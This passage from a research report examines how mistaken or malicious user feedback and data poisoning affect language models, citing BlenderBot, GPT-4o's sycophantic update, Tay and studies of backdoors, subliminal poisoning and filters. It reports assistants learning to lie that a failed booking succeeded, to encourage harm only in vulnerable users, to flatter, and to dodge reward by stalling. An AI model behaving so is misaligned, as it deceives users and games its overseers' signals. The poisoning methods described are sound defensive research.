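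Meta then used the reward model to label BlenderBot's replies as good or bad. It trained BlenderBot to imitate the good replies and used the Cringe loss to make the bad ones less likely. For each token in a bad reply, this loss lowers the token's score relative to that of another token to which the model assigns a high probability.

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the data on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. They scored its replies with the reward model and measured their word overlap with replies written by experts.

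| Deployment data added to training | Reward model score | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| Everything the users wrote | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All of the chatbot's replies, good and bad | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies with the users' raw ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Replies labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |

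Training directly on raw ratings produced less overlap with the expert replies than using no deployment data. Training a reward model on the users' ratings and then using it to label the replies improved both measures. A reward model can average out mistakes that point in different directions, and it can label the 96% of replies that nobody rated. The comparison doesn't separate these two benefits.

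The reward model scores are also partly circular, because the same model selected the training data for the last row. The overlap measure avoids this but is crude, since a good reply can use different words from the expert's.

For the full-size model, Meta repeated the process three times and added more filters. It discarded approved replies from users whose conversations contained unsafe material, and later kept only examples for which the reward model's confidence was above 80%. The share of good replies rose to 88.7%, then 90.9%, then 94.4%. Members of the public gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's replies, compared with 2.12% for the old one, although this comparison covered only 957 conversations.

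The crowdworkers' final test used 213 conversations that Meta had classed as safe, so it doesn't show how BlenderBot 3x handled hostile users. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on the labelled replies did not improve its safety. In the most adversarial conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original model. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the approved replies were themselves unsafe.

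Penalising unsafe replies did not solve this problem either. The model often became incoherent, apparently because it had learned which replies to avoid but not which to give instead. Similarly, a thumbs-down on "Canberra" doesn't give the model another answer to learn. When the team added examples of suitable safe replies, more than 99% of the model's replies were safe.

BlenderBot 3x shows that a developer can improve a chatbot with feedback that is wrong perhaps 30% of the time. But the team did not train a full-size model on the unfiltered ratings, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm those ratings would have done.

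### Hearts, goodbyes and helpfulness

An experiment at Meta provides unusually good evidence about sincere approval because it included a model trained without approval as a training signal. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant, varying only how strongly training rewarded replies likely to receive a heart. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

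| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies, because users gave so few to begin with. The change that produced it also led to a much lower score from a separate reward model for helpfulness.

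The goodbyes came from users' habit of sending a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not left. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The users were honest, but training treated a sign that a conversation was ending as a sign of quality.

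Han and colleagues also found that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct. The reward model was bad at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones and tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals. The experiment measured helpfulness and safety, not factual accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the retrained assistants made more factual errors.

### The GPT-4o update

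The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 affected far more people, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI believes that the extra reward from users' ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. If so, even weakly biased ratings could have done damage. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI withdrew all the changes together, so the recovery confirms that the update caused the problem, but not how much the ratings contributed.

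The tests before release failed partly because they relied on users' approval too. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users seemed to like it.

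In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might reduce flattery that people tire of, but it would not help much with false answers that users never discover. A model trained to agree with people would presumably also accept more false premises, but OpenAI reported no measurements of this in either of its two statements.

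### Replies as a hidden rating

Because few people click feedback buttons, developers can also infer approval from what users do next. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested several such signals on 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction, such as a long or joyful message. A 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier chose one.

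The net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the original model's. A language model judged whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| Reaction the classifier predicts | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 17% | 9% |
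| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies that would keep people talking made the chatbot more controversial, possibly because provoked users are more likely to reply. Choosing replies that would please people halved the share of controversial replies. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is about seven replies and could be chance. The drop in controversial replies is less likely to be chance.

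But a pleasant reaction is not a reliable sign that an answer is accurate. A user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may react more happily to agreement than to a correction. Pang and colleagues did not test factual accuracy. They also did not retrain the chatbot, so their results show what each signal favors, but not what would happen after repeated rounds of training.

### When users cannot see the falsehood

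Repeated training on user approval can teach a model to deceive its users, at least in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate the users of a small Llama 3 assistant. They trained the assistant with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process.

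In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and users rated the claim highly because they believed it. Users who were rating sincerely had labeled false claims as good, which amounts to a label swap without an attacker. The same could happen with any factual answer that users can't check before rating it.

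In another scenario, simulated users sought support from an AI therapist, and only 2% of them approved when it encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Making the vulnerable group smaller did little to protect it. Honest ratings from other users teach the model little about how to treat vulnerable ones. Similarly, in the backdoor experiments, clean data on other subjects gave little protection.

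Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. The assistant scored the same as the original model even after training in which 2% of users were vulnerable. In other runs, mixing safety examples into the training data improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips.

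The training data described the vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent, which made them easy to identify, although the effect remained when Williams and colleagues removed that cue. A larger weakness is that the users were simulated. The team concedes that the simulated ratings don't represent the public and calls one of the four scenarios unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

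### Campaigns against spam filters

The best first-hand reports of deliberate false feedback come from email services. Spammers have a reason to supply it because marking a message "not spam" may help similar messages get through. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large email provider. They found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to mark their own messages "not spam", and their detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts.

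*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes similar campaigns at Google. In at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google also saw false ratings made for reasons other than money. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to push down CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores.

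These reports don't show that retraining damaged a filter. Bursztein describes the Gmail campaigns as attempts and gives no figure for how much extra spam reached users. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so corrupting one classifier might have changed few decisions. Ramachandran and colleagues describe how false votes let spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer, but a vote can improve a sender's reputation immediately, without retraining.

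Experiments show that retraining could have this effect. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues controlled only 1% of the training messages for SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past email, and made it useless. But their attacker added messages to the training set, which gives more control than voting on existing messages.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous supposed case of users corrupting a model. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and said the company had overlooked that kind of attack. He did not explain how the attack worked.

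Many people believed that users had exploited a "repeat after me" command and that Tay learned the phrases it repeated. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from the security organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, presents this as fact. It adds that the abuse skewed Tay's training data, so the bot later made offensive remarks to innocent users unprompted.

The public evidence doesn't establish that retraining was the cause. The command alone would explain the repeated phrases. Unprompted remarks are better evidence of learning, but Tay might also have retrieved them from stored conversations without any change to its parameters. To settle the question, researchers would need Microsoft's training logs, or a copy of Tay from before the attack to test on the same messages. Tay does show that users will coordinate against a chatbot that learns from them.

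The poisoning campaigns reported in 2026 target web pages that AI companies scrape, not ratings. Web pages suit an attacker better because their author controls every word and can reach several companies' models at once. Someone who rates a chatbot must first get it to state the falsehood, and can influence only that company's models.

### What companies now disclose

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have recently said more about which signals they use than about how often those signals are wrong. Cursor, for example, says its autocomplete tool learns from whether users accept its suggestions. The training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each update quickly and collect users' reactions to it.

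Fast updates can correct a mistake soon after it appears, and an attacker may have to keep a campaign going through many versions. But they leave less time to inspect the data than Meta had with BlenderBot's large batches. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer may accept code that looks right and discover the fault weeks later.

Besides issuing invalid commands, Cursor's coding model learned to avoid negative rewards by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, the company reports. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The users' reactions may have been accurate. The fault lay in how Cursor turned them into a reward, so checking individual ratings would not have found it.

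None of these companies appears to have published an audit of its current feedback like the one for BlenderBot 3, so outsiders can't tell what share of the ratings behind a current model is wrong, or how many of the wrong ratings remain after filtering.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

To measure the harm from bad ratings, a company would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they include those ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts came close, but it compared training with and without the whole signal, so it can't separate the effect of misleading hearts from that of deserved ones. The BlenderBot comparisons varied how the team used the ratings, not how many were wrong. OpenAI changed several parts of its model at once.

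Public cases also overrepresent damage that is easy to notice. Millions of people can recognise flattery or racist abuse, but they might never notice a changed answer to one obscure question. Suppose someone had added 81 thumbs-ups to the BlenderBot data for one false answer, as many as the attacker needed in the theoretical example. The crowdworkers checked 2,965 of the roughly 51,000 liked replies, so their sample would have included about five of the false ones. They had not been asked to check facts, and the sample also contained about 300 liked replies that they judged bad for other reasons.

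## Tests of methods that filter or withstand bad feedback

Some training losses reduce the harm from scattered wrong ratings, and filters can find many examples that are biased or look unusual. Both are much less effective against errors that are consistent with each other or resemble good data. Experiments show that a filter with a high detection score can still leave most of an attack in place, so developers need to test the retrained model as well as the data.

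### Losses that tolerate random flips

The penalty in DPO for disagreeing with a label has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can pull hard on a model that is confidently right. Nishimori and colleagues tried *symmetric* losses instead. Let $z$ be the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. If every label flips with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

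$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(z)+\eta\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell(z)+\eta K.$$

Random flips therefore scale the loss and add a constant. If $\eta$ is below one half, neither change affects which model has the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't need to know $\eta$. This holds, for example, for the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$, which never exceeds 1. Like KTO, the sigmoid loss gives almost no weight to a label that strongly conflicts with what the model has learned.

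Nishimori and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and another on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Before training, they flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often each model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer.

| Loss | Anthropic, no flips | Anthropic, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
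|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| DPO corrected for the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss (part DPO, part sigmoid) | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did best at 40% noise, but it also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. On the Anthropic data, flipping labels lowered the score by 4.9 points with DPO and 3.7 with the sigmoid loss, so tolerance of noise accounts for only about half of the sigmoid loss's final lead. The figures are averages over ten rounds of generated answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

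The gap between the losses was larger in a test where a small network learned which of two handwritten digits was higher. With 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 58.3% with DPO's type of loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. This network made 100 passes through the data and the language models made one, so it had far more chances to memorise wrong labels. Robust losses may therefore matter more in longer training runs.

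### Flips that someone has chosen

The proof assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. An attacker who concentrates on one question breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, 41 flips left 49 ratings for Canberra and 51 for Sydney. If a share $p$ of the labels favours Canberra and $z$ measures the model's preference for Canberra, the expected sigmoid loss is

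$$p + (1-2p)\,\sigma(z).$$

When $p$ is below one half, this loss keeps falling as the model moves towards Sydney, even if the false majority is narrow. By contrast, DPO trained to its minimum would lower the belief margin by only 0.4 and leave Canberra ahead. A loss designed for random noise could therefore make a narrow false majority more damaging, although developers usually stop training long before the minimum. The closest experimental evidence is PoisonBench, where correcting DPO for random flips barely reduced the damage from deliberately chosen ones.

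Yang and colleagues designed a defence against attackers who choose which labels to flip. It scores each preference pair by how much harm flipping its label could do, then deletes the highest-scoring pairs without trying to determine whether they were flipped. They tested it on simple log-linear models with 160,000 preference pairs, 30% of them flipped, and measured how far each model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, deletion reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The test was easy because the defence was given the number of flipped labels and used the same score as the attacker.

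Deletion helped much less against flips that steered the model towards a chosen target. It lowered the divergence to 0.118, from 0.130 for a model trained without deletion but with the same extra penalty for moving away from the reference. For smaller attacks, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit. The method would also tend to keep swapped pairs of "Canberra" and "Sydney", because they probably score low.

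### Tracing errors to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's error on a chosen test would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. This is much cheaper than retraining the model once for each example. The influence of training example $i$ is

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

The last factor describes how the example pushes on the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how strongly the whole dataset resists changes to the parameters. The first factor converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in test error. A positive score means the example makes the model worse on the test. The formula assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum, so the scores are approximate for neural networks.

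Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this method to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. For the test, they used trusted pairs in which the better answer was concise or unflattering. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random corrupted pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUROC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for simpler scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing.

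The method also found errors in the unaltered data. Human judges considered 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They considered 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the other 15 ties, so deleting everything the method flags would also remove good data.

As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the trusted pairs from a different dataset, the detection score fell to 0.62. To find ratings that promote Sydney as Australia's capital, a developer would presumably need a trusted question about the capital or something close to it. A developer who already suspects that the model has been taught the wrong capital can ask it. Influence scores may be more useful once the developer has found the error, for identifying the ratings that caused it, including any on other subjects.

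Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, tried to detect poisoned examples without knowing the attack. He calculated each example's influence twice, the second time after adding a phrase meant to reverse the sentiment of the text. This should change the sign of an ordinary example's influence, so Li flagged examples whose influence was strong and kept the same sign. He tested the method on a small T5 model trained on 50,000 examples, including 1,000 that taught it to judge texts mentioning James Bond as positive.

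The method flagged 653 examples, but only 23 were poisoned. A random selection of that size would have contained about 13. After Li deleted the flagged examples and retrained the model, its rate of positive judgments returned to about the clean level, even though 977 poisoned examples remained. Li attributes the recovery to removing a few critical examples. But the attack had raised the overall rate only from 62.1% to 64.4%, and he did not try deleting 653 random examples, so chance could explain much of the recovery. He also chose test texts with many of the attacker's keywords, which a developer unaware of the attack could not do.

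In a second experiment, which gave better results, Li trained a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on maths problems, 1% of which taught it to give a fixed reply whenever James Bond appeared. Of the 100 examples with the strongest suspicious influence, 15 were poisoned, and deleting all 100 eliminated the planted reply. In the first experiment, none of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss was poisoned, so deleting high-loss examples would have worked badly. The model in that first experiment had made ten passes through the data, and Wan and colleagues had already found that high-loss filtering works less well once a model has learned the poison.

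### Judging a filter by the model it produces

A detection score doesn't reliably predict how much a filter will protect the retrained model. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) showed this with an attack that changes only labels, so it is relevant to dishonest raters. The attacker chose 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 so that a network trained on the dataset would learn a backdoor. In one case, the network classified 94.7% of dog images as cats when they contained a faint wave pattern, although no training image had that pattern.

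Dey and Islam then compared several filters. They had each filter delete the same number of images, about 5% of the training set, and retrained the network from scratch on the rest.

| Filter | Detection score | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each label with those of similar images | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels | 0.959 | 67.3% |
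| Compare each image with the average image of each class | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The filter with the lowest detection score gave the best protection. The score is based on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but a filter deletes only those at the top. Even a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of these altered dogs as cats, so the best filter still left a substantial part of the attack.

A filter also works badly if it relies on a model that has learned the wrong labels. When Dey and Islam measured the similarity of images with DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels, the first filter scored 0.967. When they used the poisoned network instead, the score fell to 0.546, almost the same as guessing. A developer could similarly check feedback ratings with the version of the chatbot from before the retraining. That version should detect a false claim about Canberra,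 but it would be little help with recent events.

These filters can miss a wrong label when the image closely resembles the class it was mislabelled as. Dogs and cats look alike, so an attacker can find dogs whose neighbours are mostly cats. Trucks and deer don't overlap in this way, and on that pair the class-average filter reduced the attack's success from 99.7% to 0.2%. On dogs and cats, the same filter caught only 1.4% of the flipped labels when the attacker knew about it. Against such an attacker, one filter caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but the retrained networks were about equally vulnerable.

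### Poison that no single example reveals

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to pass filters that examine the data. They instructed a "teacher" model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to admire a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave short answers to about 52,000 everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. The team deleted every answer that search patterns or another language model flagged as referring to the target. They trained four "student" models on the rest and asked them to name their favourite leader, country and so on.

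The students often named the target, while models trained on ordinary short answers almost never did. This also happened when the teacher and student came from different companies. The table averages results over four targets for two of the students, using data from Gemma.

| Treatment of the training data | GPT-4.1 names the target | GPT-4.1 mini names the target |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a random 10% | 57% | 60% |
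| Delete what an informed judge flags | 52% | 50% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 39% | 33% |

The judge, also a language model, was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. The same kind of filter caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word, so a generally weak judge doesn't explain the failure here. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, though mentions of the United Kingdom rose.

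Ordinary users could hardly carry out this attack, because the attacker wrote all the answers in the main experiments. The attack also planted a preference rather than a false fact. When the team mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so adding a large volume of honest data should weaken the attack.

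### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also make the effect of poisoning worse. *Homeopathic Learning* describes a small network trained to read handwritten digits. The training set included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all wrongly labelled 7. It also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network read 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

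The language model Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. A copy of the model with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on them. After training on the same lists mixed with 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy wrote for other users, it answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training for equally long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

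The likely reason is that the poisoned data always contains both the task and the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary chat. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. *Homeopathic Learning* expresses this in a simple regression model, where the share of the teacher's behaviour that appears in chat is

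$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the poisoning to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% with no clean data or only unrelated clean data, and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

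Experiments with Qwen3-8B also support the role of similarity between the clean and poisoned data. In the experiment that trained the model to cheat under a special system prompt, 6.7% of its replies under that prompt were misaligned after training on the poisoned data alone. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the data. It was 9.7% when the clean data consisted of general instructions and 6.0% when it consisted of maths problems.

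For feedback, this means honest ratings about Australia's capital should protect the answer to the plain question, but could also teach the model to say "Sydney" when a prompt contains a phrase that only the dishonest raters used. Removing usernames and other signs of where an example came from might prevent this. In the German experiment, removing the names from all prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings. A shared writing style would be harder to remove. These results come from small models and deliberately constructed poison, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in real feedback.

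### Checking users and comparing models

Two good ways for developers to address these failures are to judge users as well as individual ratings, and to test the retrained model before releasing it.

Weighting ratings by each user's history would limit the influence of someone who repeatedly approves falsehoods, and the SafetyMix results generally support checking users as well as messages. But an attacker with 81 accounts could submit one false rating from each, leaving no pattern in any account's history. Hijacked accounts, like those spammers used against email filters, may even have good records.

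Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining data checks, secure infrastructure, tests of the finished model and monitoring after release, so that no single defence has to catch everything. They argue that standard evaluations can detect a general loss of ability or a consistent political bias relatively easily. Draganov and colleagues found some support for this claim about bias. When they asked their pro-Reagan models direct questions, a judge found something wrong in every evaluation, though it also wrongly flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool, Petri, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

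A test also has to cover the behaviour that changed, and OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic update did not cover sycophancy. To find a single false fact, a developer could compare the old and new models question by question and look for sharp falls in the belief margin. The developer could then check the fact and use influence scores to look for the ratings that caused the change.

Factual questions from the feedback would make a good test set, because dishonest ratings most directly target the answers to those questions. The test should ask each question both in the user's original wording and in plain wording, in case the false answer appears only with a particular phrase. It should also use a model trained on the complete mixture of data, not on the new feedback alone. No published study appears to have measured how many planted falsehoods such a test would find.
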